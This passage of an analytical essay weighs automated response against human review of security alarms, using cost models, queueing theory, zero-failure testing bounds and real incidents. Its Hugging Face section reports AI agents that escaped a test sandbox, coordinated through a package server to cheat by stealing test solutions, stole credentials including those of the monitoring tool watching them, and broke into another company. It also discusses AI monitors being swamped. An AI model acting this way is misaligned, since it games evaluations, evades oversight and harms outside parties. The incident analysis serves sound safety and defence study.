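| Imperfect, takes 1 hour | 1.7% | 18% |
| Imperfect, takes more than 66 minutes | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The machine should send the engineer only the alarms whose chance of being real falls between the two thresholds. An alarm with a 40% chance of being real should go to her if she takes 45 minutes, but should trigger isolation at once if she takes an hour. If she takes more than 66 minutes, no alarm is worth sending to her.

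Her mistakes also narrow the range of cases worth sending to her. Asking her about an event that is almost certainly harmless costs about $100,000 on average, because she has a 10% chance of approving a $1 million outage.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has a simpler test, comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, people cannot approve each action individually, and the organisation has to choose between automating more and not automating at all.

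### Every escalation joins a queue

The table treats the engineer's response time as fixed, but it depends on how many other alarms are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for work that arrives at random:

average wait = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v)/2] × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, and v measures how much review times vary. As ρ approaches one, the wait grows without limit. Suppose reviews take ten minutes on average, and vary enough that v = 1 (an exponential distribution). For the server example, this gives:

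| Alarms sent per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision | Average damage per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 13 minutes | $0.15 million |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | $0.56 million |
| 4.8 | 80% | 50 minutes | $3.1 million |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes | $5.5 million |

At three alarms an hour, the engineer is idle half the time and decides in 20 minutes on average. An attack that lasts exactly 20 minutes does $15,000 of damage. But about one alarm in 28 takes more than 66 minutes, long enough for the full $10 million loss, and these cases raise the average damage to $560,000. A team can therefore have too many escalations well before its reviewers look busy.

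The price of an escalation should include the delay it causes for other alarms. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the congestion cost of reviewer time, θ. They model people checking AI-generated work, where the best policy is to check an item only if

probability of an error > θ/(κK)

K is the expected loss from an error that escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the threshold and the queue together because each depends on the other. More checking lengthens the queue, and a longer queue makes each check less worthwhile. In their example, when risky items become more common, the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets through suspicious items that would have been checked before.

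In a security incident, a single cause may set off many alarms at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of flags from AI monitors could overwhelm human reviewers and leave AI agents free to act while the flags await review. It suggests that governments treat lengthening review times as a sign that they may need to intervene. An organisation could also tie its escalation thresholds to the current queue, so that the machine isolates more cases itself when the wait is long.

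The order of the queue matters too. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, several agents share one person, and each agent can also search records for the answer it needs. In one example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search, because she will then probably be free sooner for the third. So no score computed from each task separately can always give the best order.

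The study's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask a person. The method assumes that the probabilities are known and that each period of delay adds the same cost, so the saving may not be as large for fast-growing attacks.

### Mistakes that nobody reviews

Escalating doubtful cases can't catch a mistake that the machine makes confidently. On familiar data from the Columbia River, Yu and colleagues found that Chow's simple rule cost 0.416 review units a day, compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate estimate of the risk of error. Partial versions of two learning-to-defer methods each cost more than one unit. But at ten other river stations, the same classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, and Chow's rule escalated only 8% to 36% of days. A separate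 check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, which was safe but meant reviewing everything.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating cases according to how likely help is to improve the result, not just how uncertain the agent is. Nobody can tell whether help would have improved a case that was never escalated, so the algorithm also escalates a small random share of the cases it would otherwise keep. In the server example, the engineer could review a random sample of the alarms that the monitor had closed to estimate how often it dismissed real attacks.

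An unreviewed mistake can also lead to others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that in 38 of 152 coded incidents, an agent misunderstood the situation and carried the error into later actions. All 152 incidents were failures, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

The cost-per-action formula from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows how such spreading errors affect the best share of autonomous actions, a. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best share is either none or all, depending on whether the harm h from an unreviewed action is greater than the review cost c_r. If they do spread, each additional unreviewed action is more harmful than the last, and the cost can be lowest in between, at

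a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

Sending only some cases to a person is best when h < c_r < h(1 + 2β), where c_r is the cost of a review and h is the harm from an unreviewed action. The source's examples use β = 1.5, so in them this holds when a review costs between one and four times that harm.

| Harm per unreviewed action, as a share of review cost | Best share of autonomous actions |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 100% |
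| 30% | 78% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 100% or more | 0% |

The source gives a best share of 78% when the harm is "a third" of the review cost, but 78% is the result for a harm of 30%. The best share is sensitive to such differences, and nobody has estimated the parameters from data, so these percentages are not recommendations for any real system.

The formula also treats the review cost as fixed. If a queue doubled that cost, the agent in the 80% row would move to 40%, and its best share of autonomous actions would rise from 8% to 50%.

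Bartolucci and Vivo, by contrast, find that when tasks are identical, the average wait is shortest if either all or none go through AI, provided the team can keep up in both cases. Their model doesn't include errors that spread from one task to the next. They expect a mixture to make sense when some tasks suit AI better than others, which is also the reason for escalating only some alarms.

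## The case against relying on expected loss

One objection to relying on expected loss is that nobody knows the inputs for the worst disasters. Every calculation so far needs a base rate, error rates for the machine and the person, and a loss for each kind of mistake. An organisation can estimate these for stolen passwords, which it sees often, but not for an AI system taking over a power grid, which has never happened. Another objection is that some decisions need a person who can be held accountable for them, even if all the inputs are known and the machine has the lower expected loss.

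### What a clean record proves

Suppose a new responder has examined n harmless events and acted against none of them. Its false-positive rate f may still be above zero. If the events are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It bounds the rate with 95% confidence, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large n.

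Showing that f is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no false alarms, or about 4.7 million with one. Axelsson's site, with 100,000 events a day, could collect three million in a month, provided someone confirmed that the events were harmless. A missile-launch system tested only on NORAD's first-stage alarms, at 143 a year, would need about 21,000 years. The trials must also differ, because three million runs of the same maintenance job provide little more evidence than one run.

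Miss rates are harder to bound because the trials have to be real threats. A responder must catch about 300 attacks without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%. For a catastrophe with no past cases, testers can only simulate the threat. The rule also applies to base rates. Dividing 3 by 37 gives the 8% limit that Barrett and colleagues calculated for inadvertent nuclear war.

A bound of 3/n is an upper limit on the error rate, so treating it as an estimate can distort a comparison. Suppose an engineer has made 10 mistakes in 3,000 reviews, a rate of 0.33%, and a new responder has made none in 300. The responder's bound is 1%, so it looks three times worse. But a responder exactly as accurate as the engineer would make no mistakes in 300 reviews 37% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way can make comparisons incoherent,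 and that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. For example, if 300 trials reveal none of ten possible faults, adding ten separate bounds gives a total of 10%, although the same trials bound the total at 1%.

The usual estimate of a failure's probability, events divided by trials, is zero if the failure has never been observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Quigley and Revie, who consider that estimate inadequate for risk-averse decisions.

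An analyst can instead start from a prior, a probability distribution describing what she believed before seeing the data. With few data, the prior largely determines the answer. If she considers every launch probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, one leader's refusal to launch brings her average estimate to one third, the figure in Barrett and colleagues' model. If her prior has an average of 1% and carries as much weight as 100 past cases, the same refusal lowers the average only to 0.99%.

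### Failures that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three assumes that testers choose the number of trials in advance. If they start again after every false alarm and stop at the first clean run of three million trials, they will eventually get one, whatever the true rate. At a rate of two in a million, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, but the successful run would look the same as one from a much safer responder.

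Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a test that bounds the chance that an AI agent's next session will contain a new kind of failure. The test stays valid however often developers check the results. It tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below a chosen limit. She loses money when a new kind of failure appears and gains a little when none does. As long as the chance is above the limit, the odds are against her, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20. Developers can stop testing if she reaches that point.

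In a test on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The rule of three would give a 10% bound after 30 trials without a failure, but these sessions did contain failures, and new kinds kept appearing. Using a language model to label most sessions reduced the number that needed accurate labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. Since showing a limit of one in ten took thousands of sessions, showing a limit of one in a million looks infeasible for complex agents.

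Li and colleagues also explain that no amount of testing helps if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials then give no information about the next one. Their method works because the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers see more kinds. It can correct for a mix of test tasks that differs from the real mix, but only if testers know how the two differ. Nobody knows this for an unprecedented catastrophe, or for an attacker who changes tactics in response to the defence.

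### How much evidence a large loss requires

With the server example's original figures, automatic isolation can be worthwhile only when the base rate is above $500/L. An organisation that has seen no cases of a particular threat in 3L/$500 events can use the rule of three to show, with about 95% confidence, that the threat's base rate is below this level.

| Full loss, L | Base rate below which automation can't pay | Events without a threat needed to show this | Time at 100,000 events a day |
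|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 14 hours |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 60 days |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 20 billion | 60 billion | About 1,600 years |

For ordinary intrusions, experience can settle the question quickly. For a global catastrophe it can't, so someone has to judge the base rate.

Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, report that people estimate proportions fairly well unless the proportions are close to zero or one. People tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as the same, but for a $1 billion loss, automation could be worthwhile at the first rate and not at the second. Weather forecasters are one of the few groups that make good numerical predictions, and they soon find out whether they were right.

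People are better at comparing quantities that differ by a factor of less than 1,000. This supports splitting a tiny probability into several larger ones, as the nuclear fault trees do. But someone still has to judge each part, including the chance that a leader believes a false warning.

### Losses without a limit

The action threshold F/(F + B) approaches zero as B, the loss that acting prevents, grows. If a rogue AI could cause human extinction, and someone counts extinction as an infinite loss, then acting is better than ignoring the alarm at any probability above zero. The false-positive rate then no longer matters, and the case for automatic action would be just as strong if the alarm were wrong a billion times for every time it was right.

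An unbounded F reverses the result. If a mistaken action could cause an infinite loss and the threat could not, the threshold would be 100%, and the responder should never act. If both could, both options would have infinite expected losses, and comparing those losses would not show which option is better. This problem matters in practice for the most drastic responses to an AI system, such as the power shutdown in Gruetzemacher's framework.

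Large but finite losses avoid the paradox. If the harm from a mistaken action (F) is a tenth of the harm a timely one prevents (L), the threshold is 9.1%, whether the losses are in thousands or trillions. But if F stays fixed, doubling L roughly halves the base rate at which automation becomes worthwhile, so whoever chooses L largely decides the result.

Even if L is infinite, the better option is whichever leaves the smaller chance of catastrophe, and that may still be human review. If the machine misses 10% of catastrophic threats, and a person misses 5% and can still stop the rest when she arrives, the person is the better choice. Automation is better only if waiting for her would let more than about another 5% of those threats become unstoppable.

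### Criteria that need no probabilities

Under expected loss, a 1% chance of losing $10 million counts the same as a certain loss of $100,000. Most decision-makers are risk-averse, according to Sheridan and Nadler, and would pay more than $100,000 to avoid the gamble. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria alongside expected value. Two well-known criteria in decision theory use no probabilities.

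Minimax chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. An action's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action would have brought in that situation. Minimax regret chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

The table applies both to an alarm on the order system, where a mistaken isolation costs $1 million. The alarm has an 8.3% chance of being real, and a reliable engineer takes an hour to respond. As in the earlier examples, the figures exclude the cost of an outage during a real attack.

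| | Attack is real | Event is harmless | Expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | No loss | $1 million | $917,000 | $1 million |
| Wait for the engineer | $4.1 million | No loss | $338,000 | $4.1 million |

Waiting has the lower expected loss, but isolating is the choice under minimax regret. Isolating is also the minimax choice here, because one action in each situation has zero loss, which makes the regrets equal to the losses.

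Minimax regret would lead to the same choice even if only one alarm in a billion were real. With two actions, it always leads to the choice that would minimise expected loss if the threat had a 50% chance of being real. An organisation that adopts it because it distrusts its estimate of 8.3% is therefore acting as if the probability were 50%, which is almost certainly a worse estimate.

The choice under minimax regret can also depend on options that the criterion rejects. Suppose a company receives an alert that an intruder is sending out stolen files. Isolating the servers would limit the loss to $5 million in a real attack and cost $1 million in a false alarm. Waiting would cost $5.5 million in a real attack and nothing in a false alarm. The greatest regret is $1 million for isolating and $0.5 million for waiting, so the criterion favours waiting. Suppose the company could also disconnect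 all its systems, at a cost of $3 million in a real attack and $10 million in a false alarm. The criterion rejects this option because its greatest regret is $10 million. But because disconnecting would cost the least in a real attack, adding it raises the greatest regret to $2 million for isolating and $2.5 million for waiting, so the criterion now favours isolating.

For a nuclear launch, waiting is the better choice under minimax regret. If, as before, a mistaken launch causes a loss of L and an early launch in a real attack reduces the loss by a tenth of L, the greatest regret is L for launching and a tenth of L for waiting. Minimax ranks the two equally because the worst outcome of either is a loss of L. These criteria are most useful when one mistake is clearly much worse than the other and nobody can defend a probability.

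### A cap on catastrophic mistakes

An organisation can also keep expected loss for most purposes but set a fixed limit on the chance of a wrongful catastrophic action. It then chooses the responder with the lowest expected loss among those within the limit. The limit alone would not be enough, because a responder that never acts always meets it. The main advantage is that checking the limit requires evidence only about f, which testers can measure on harmless events, and not about the probability or size of an unprecedented threat.

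Suppose an automated responder that can shut down a power grid examines a million harmless events a year, and its operator accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. The false-positive rate must then be no higher than one in a billion. Demonstrating that directly would take three billion trials without a false positive, or 3,000 years of events.

The operator could instead require two independent detectors to agree. Each would need a false-positive rate of only about one in 32,000, which would take about 95,000 clean trials, or five weeks, to establish. But if one harmless event in a million triggered both detectors, perhaps because of a shared software fault, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 1,000 times the limit. Five weeks of testing each detector separately would probably not reveal such a fault. The operator therefore still needs evidence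 about rare failures under a cap, but can use the cap to identify which evidence to look for.

A cap on false positives also has a cost. If the organisation in the server example limits its monitor's false-positive rate to 0.1%, detection falls from 90% to 70%. Per 1,000 events, this prevents nine mistaken isolations but adds an average of $2 million in losses, so the cap makes sense only if a mistaken isolation costs at least about $220,000.

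### Decisions that need an answerable person

Opponents of automation could want an officer to decide even if they were certain that an automated air-defence system shot down fewer innocent aircraft than officers did. In their view, the state owes anyone it may kill a decision by someone who has considered that particular case and can answer for it. Expected loss counts the death correctly, but a state that relied on it could offer the family only an error rate as an explanation.

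In debates over autonomous weapons, people who hold this view ask for meaningful human control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if a fully autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Its programmers and commander might not have been able to predict its actions, and punishing a machine makes little sense. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

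Human approval alone doesn't meet those conditions. Sheridan and Nadler describe how a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The airliner had drifted into Soviet airspace after its crew left the autopilot in the wrong mode. Soviet pilots mistook it for a US Air Force RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. When the airliner climbed on instructions from Tokyo, the pursuing pilot thought it was trying to evade him. He obeyed an order to shoot. People made every decision, but they relied on false information. An approval requirement therefore has to guarantee reviewers time and a separate source of evidence, both of which add to the delay.

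A person may also notice harms that the designers left out of the calculation. Sheridan and Nadler recall that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared computers to the talisman in *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a family wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for their son's death. A responder that minimises financial loss could disconnect a server that a hospital needs, because nobody included harm to patients in F. The engineer might stop it if she knows that the hospital uses the server.

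### Replies, and where they fail

Defenders of calculation reply that an organisation that refuses to calculate is still choosing a policy. If it always waits an hour for the engineer, it accepts $4.1 million of damage in each of the 90 real attacks to avoid 999 mistaken isolations. That is sensible only if each mistake costs at least $370,000, and a manager who thinks the true cost is $50,000 should want to know this. The reply works well for servers, but it is weaker against someone who holds that a machine must never decide to kill. She is not assigning a very large loss to a wrongful death. She rejects the exchange itself, much as a doctor would refuse to kill one patient to save five. She can use the calculation to estimate the losses that follow from her rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

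Waiting for human approval can also kill people. If a ship's crew has to approve each shot at incoming missiles, some missiles may arrive before the crew responds, and the sailors who die have as strong a claim to protection as anyone else. This argument is persuasive when the automated action destroys only a missile, but less so when the target might be an airliner, since many people think it worse to kill passengers who threaten nobody than to fail to stop an attack. The argument also fails where acting sooner would save few lives, as with an early nuclear launch.

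A third answer is that responsibility can belong to whoever sets the rule in advance. A manager who approves automatic isolation has weeks to consider the evidence, while the engineer has minutes. If the manager signs a rule that she expects to cause 999 mistaken isolations per 100,000 events, she can't later call them unforeseeable. Sheridan and Nadler likewise warn against blaming the operators closest to an error too quickly, and cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that designers' errors contribute significantly to failures of automation. They also report that the blame culture in air traffic control discouraged controllers from reporting mistakes. An organisation that makes one engineer answerable for every alarm may similarly lose the records it needs to estimate that engineer's error rates.

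But a manager can answer only for what she could reasonably foresee. When an automated responder meets a kind of event that nobody tested, her approval of its average result explains little about what it decides. Responsibility can also spread across the vendor that built the detector, the team that set its threshold and the manager who relied on both, until none of them accepts it. The organisation can reduce this problem by naming one person for each rule, recording the error rates she relied on and limiting automatic action to the conditions in which those rates were measured. Unfamiliar events would then go to a person, who might have too little time to decide in a fast-moving catastrophe.

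## How much harm accrues while people deliberate

Whether a person has time to decide depends on how fast the harm grows, D(t), and how long the response takes, t. The server example assumed damage that doubles every five minutes and an engineer who takes between 20 minutes and several hours to answer. Records of real incidents suggest which values are realistic, and show that the wait for approval can be a small part of the delay.

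### The parts of delay

The time between the start of an attack and its end has four parts:

total delay = detection + attribution + approval + execution

Detection is the time until something raises an alarm. Attribution is the time it takes to work out what the alarm means and which account or system is responsible. Approval is the time a person with authority takes to decide, and execution is the time it takes to carry out the decision.

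Automating the response removes the wait for approval and may shorten attribution, because the system can act on a score before anyone understands the cause. It can't shorten detection, which comes before the alarm. The damage done during detection, D(0), is the same whether a machine or a person responds. If an attack goes unnoticed for two days and approval then takes half an hour, automating approval removes about 1% of the delay.

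When damage doubles every five minutes, cutting five minutes from any of the four parts roughly halves the damage, as long as it is still below the full loss. An organisation should therefore start with the part that is cheapest to shorten.

### Worms and fast intruders

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It spread across the internet on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The whole program fitted in one small packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

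*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because the copies were clogging the networks. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, which numbered at least 75,000. An engineer who took five minutes to answer a page would have missed nearly all of the growth.

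In the server example, the damage reaches the break-even point after about nine doublings, which take 76 seconds at Slammer's speed. No approval process is that fast. Automating the approval would not have been enough either, because detection and execution also have to fit into those 76 seconds. The better option for administrators was to install the fix Microsoft had published six months earlier.

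Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how quickly a defence would have to react to contain a worm. They simulated Code Red, which infected about 360,000 machines in 2001, and aimed to keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. The defence had to react within about 20 minutes if it blocked the addresses of infected machines, or within about two hours if it filtered out the worm's code. Blocking addresses allows less time because the defence has to identify every newly infected machine, while a single filter stops all copies.

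Two hours is long enough for people to approve a filter, but a worm that probed ten times as fast would leave about 12 minutes, because the time available is inversely proportional to the probing rate. Both figures assume that every network takes part.

Human intruders who explore a network are slower than worms. CrowdStrike defines "breakout time" as the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine. Its average was 29 minutes for 2025, down from 48 minutes for 2024 and 62 minutes for 2023. The sample consists of criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike's staff observed, mostly at its customers, so it leaves out undetected intrusions and organisations that use other products.

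Breakout time also doesn't measure damage, since an intruder who reaches a second machine after 29 minutes may need hours to find anything valuable. A half-hour review would often give the intruder time to reach another machine. That is a reason to isolate single machines automatically, but not necessarily a whole network.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions.

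The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

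The times in the table are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's August technical report and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), in which the consultancy noze summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes on Artifactory and later use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
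| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but let it continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find the compromise and take Artifactory offline. |
| 7 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 Hugging Face user credentials that they found in a public dataset. |
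| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server reveals its secrets to an agent. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system. |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access. |
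| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut down the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |

OpenAI dates the administrator access slightly later, to around midnight. In both accounts, the agents went from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

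OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned three days later that its own agents were the attacker. Investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

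### Where the time went

About 58 hours passed between the first leaked secrets and the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Neither company's account mentions anyone waiting for permission to act. Detection and attribution therefore probably took up most of those 58 hours.

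Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that automated detection found the attack. A language model sorted through security records, and the connections between signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The agents had done most of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody was paged that quickly that weekend.

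An automated responder that isolated servers only on severe alarms would have waited as long as the staff did, but one that acted on weaker signals might have stopped the agents on Saturday. Taking one data-processing server out of service does little harm, so it can be worth doing on evidence too weak to justify waking an engineer. Being able to act on weak evidence is a better argument for automation here than saving the time an approval would have taken, though it depends on how many harmless events produce the same signals.

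Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the attack afterwards, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open model on its own machines. A defender who relies on AI for attribution could lose time to similar refusals during an attack.

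On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff correctly linked it to the test. They decided they did not need to stop the test, and the agents kept control of Artifactory for another eight days. In the model, this was a miss by the reviewer, part of m_H, so a faster review would not have helped. An automated responder with authority to stop the test would have avoided the miss and interrupted only one run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that a team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access a month earlier.

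However, stopping the run in June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and fixed the flaw the agents had used. When tests resumed two days later, the agents found another way to the internet within about a day. An early stop prevents harm only if people use the time to find out how the agents got out.

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours from the alert to begin shutting down the tests. The report doesn't divide those hours between attribution and approval, but the damage done during them is on record.

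| Time after the alert | What the agents did in OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Gained full control of a machine outside their container |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | Created a new administrator account on Artifactory |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders began to stop the tests |

The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A long delay can therefore give an intruder the means to avoid detection later, as well as adding to the damage.

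The shutdown was also slow. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the workloads of the main model's family until 23 July, and it found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As OpenAI words it, people carry out this pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. The company is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers.

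This is a time-out like the one in the server example. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, the test pauses when the staff are unsure, which makes sense when a pause loses only some computing time and a few hours of work.

If the rule had applied on 19 July and both steps had taken the full 30 minutes, the staff would have paused the tests at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. So a person could probably have prevented most of the listed damage, provided the pause took effect immediately.

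OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible but weak, because the company made it after learning what to look for. A page would also have achieved little if staff had reacted as they did on 27 June.

### The waiting period in nuclear plants

Nuclear design rules have accounted for operators' response time for decades. When engineers analyse whether a plant can survive an accident, they assume that the operators take no helpful action for an initial period. The German standard for reactor protection, KTA 3501, sets this period at 30 minutes, and British regulators use about the same figure. In the American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, the period depends on the type of accident and the actions the operators have to take.

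The rule requires the plant to stay within its safety limits if operators do nothing during the period, though they may act sooner. Engineers calculate how each accident would develop with nobody at the controls. If the plant would exceed a limit before the period ends, an automatic system has to prevent it. Otherwise, the engineers can leave the action to people.

The main justification is that people need time to understand what is happening. An accident can set off hundreds of alarms at once, and a quick decision may be a bad one. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started to add cooling water automatically. Operators cut back the flow less than five minutes into the accident because an instrument reading led them to believe that the reactor had too much water. The reactor was losing water through a valve stuck open, and part of the core melted.

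Swain and Guttmann (1983), in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, estimated how a control-room crew's chance of failing to diagnose an accident falls with time. The third column below applies their estimates to the server example, assuming that the engineer uses all the time allowed and that an undiagnosed attack causes the full loss.

| Time allowed | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Expected loss per real attack |
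|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | $1.0 million |
| 20 minutes | 1% | $115,000 |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | $73,000 |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% | $4.1 million |

The earlier comparisons treated the engineer's miss rate as fixed, so every extra minute of review only added damage. If her miss rate falls as she spends longer on the review, a slower review can be better than a fast one. With these figures, half an hour is the best of the four options. But if the damage doubled every minute, ten minutes of review would lead to an expected loss of $1.9 million, and 20 minutes to the full loss. When damage grows that fast, no length of human review works well, so the first response has to be automatic.

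The handbook's figures are largely based on expert judgement and describe a trained crew already in the control room. A single engineer who has just woken up would almost certainly do worse.

Reactors also suit automatic protection better than computer networks do. Engineers know in advance which accidents the system must handle, and no attacker inside the reactor is trying to deceive the sensors. The first response is usually to shut the reactor down, so a false alarm mainly means lost electricity. Protection systems often have four separate sensor channels and act when two of them agree, so one faulty sensor can neither trigger a shutdown nor prevent one.

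A security team could still borrow the method by assuming that no person will respond for the first 30 minutes and checking what an intruder could reach in that time. If that access is unacceptable, the team could automate the response or make the network harder to move through. At Hugging Face, a configuration error had given administrator rights over several clusters to a shared credential. Correcting the error beforehand would have slowed the agents without requiring anyone to make a decision during the attack.

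### The shape of the damage curve

Slammer's spread fits the exponential curve, at least until it ran out of room to grow. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports the company's view that human attackers could have found the same flaws, and that the difference was speed. But the agents were far slower than a worm. They ran their first command on one server at 16:07 on 11 July, and by 19:53 they were building a presence on 11 machines. If the number grew smoothly, it doubled about once an hour. At that rate, the nine doublings in the server example would take nearly ten hours, so a half-hour wait for approval would be acceptable, but a wait until Monday morning would not.

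The number of machines is a poor measure of the damage, though, because the agents advanced mostly in jumps. They made four in the six and a half hours after their first command, or about one every 100 minutes. They found a key to the company's source code, took full control of a machine, copied a key to the company's private network and gained administrator access to several clusters.

Suppose such jumps occur at random at an average rate of r per hour, and each adds the same damage J. Then

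expected damage after t hours = r·J·t

Each jump does sudden damage, but the average damage grows steadily over time. At the Hugging Face rate, a half-hour review has about a 26% chance of allowing at least one more jump. As with any steady loss, the break-even delay depends heavily on the costs. The formula probably understates the danger of a long wait, because each stolen credential makes the next jump easier. The rate also comes from a single intrusion.

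Some of the harm was also reversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, though it still had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a security course. It could not take back the source code that the agents downloaded on 13 July. That download came almost 33 hours after the first command, so a person alerted in time could have prevented it. A pilot at V1 or a leader with a missile warning may have only seconds or minutes before the irreversible step. In such cases, the average rate of damage is of little use, and the organisation needs to estimate how soon that step could happen.

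## How often automated responders and human reviewers err

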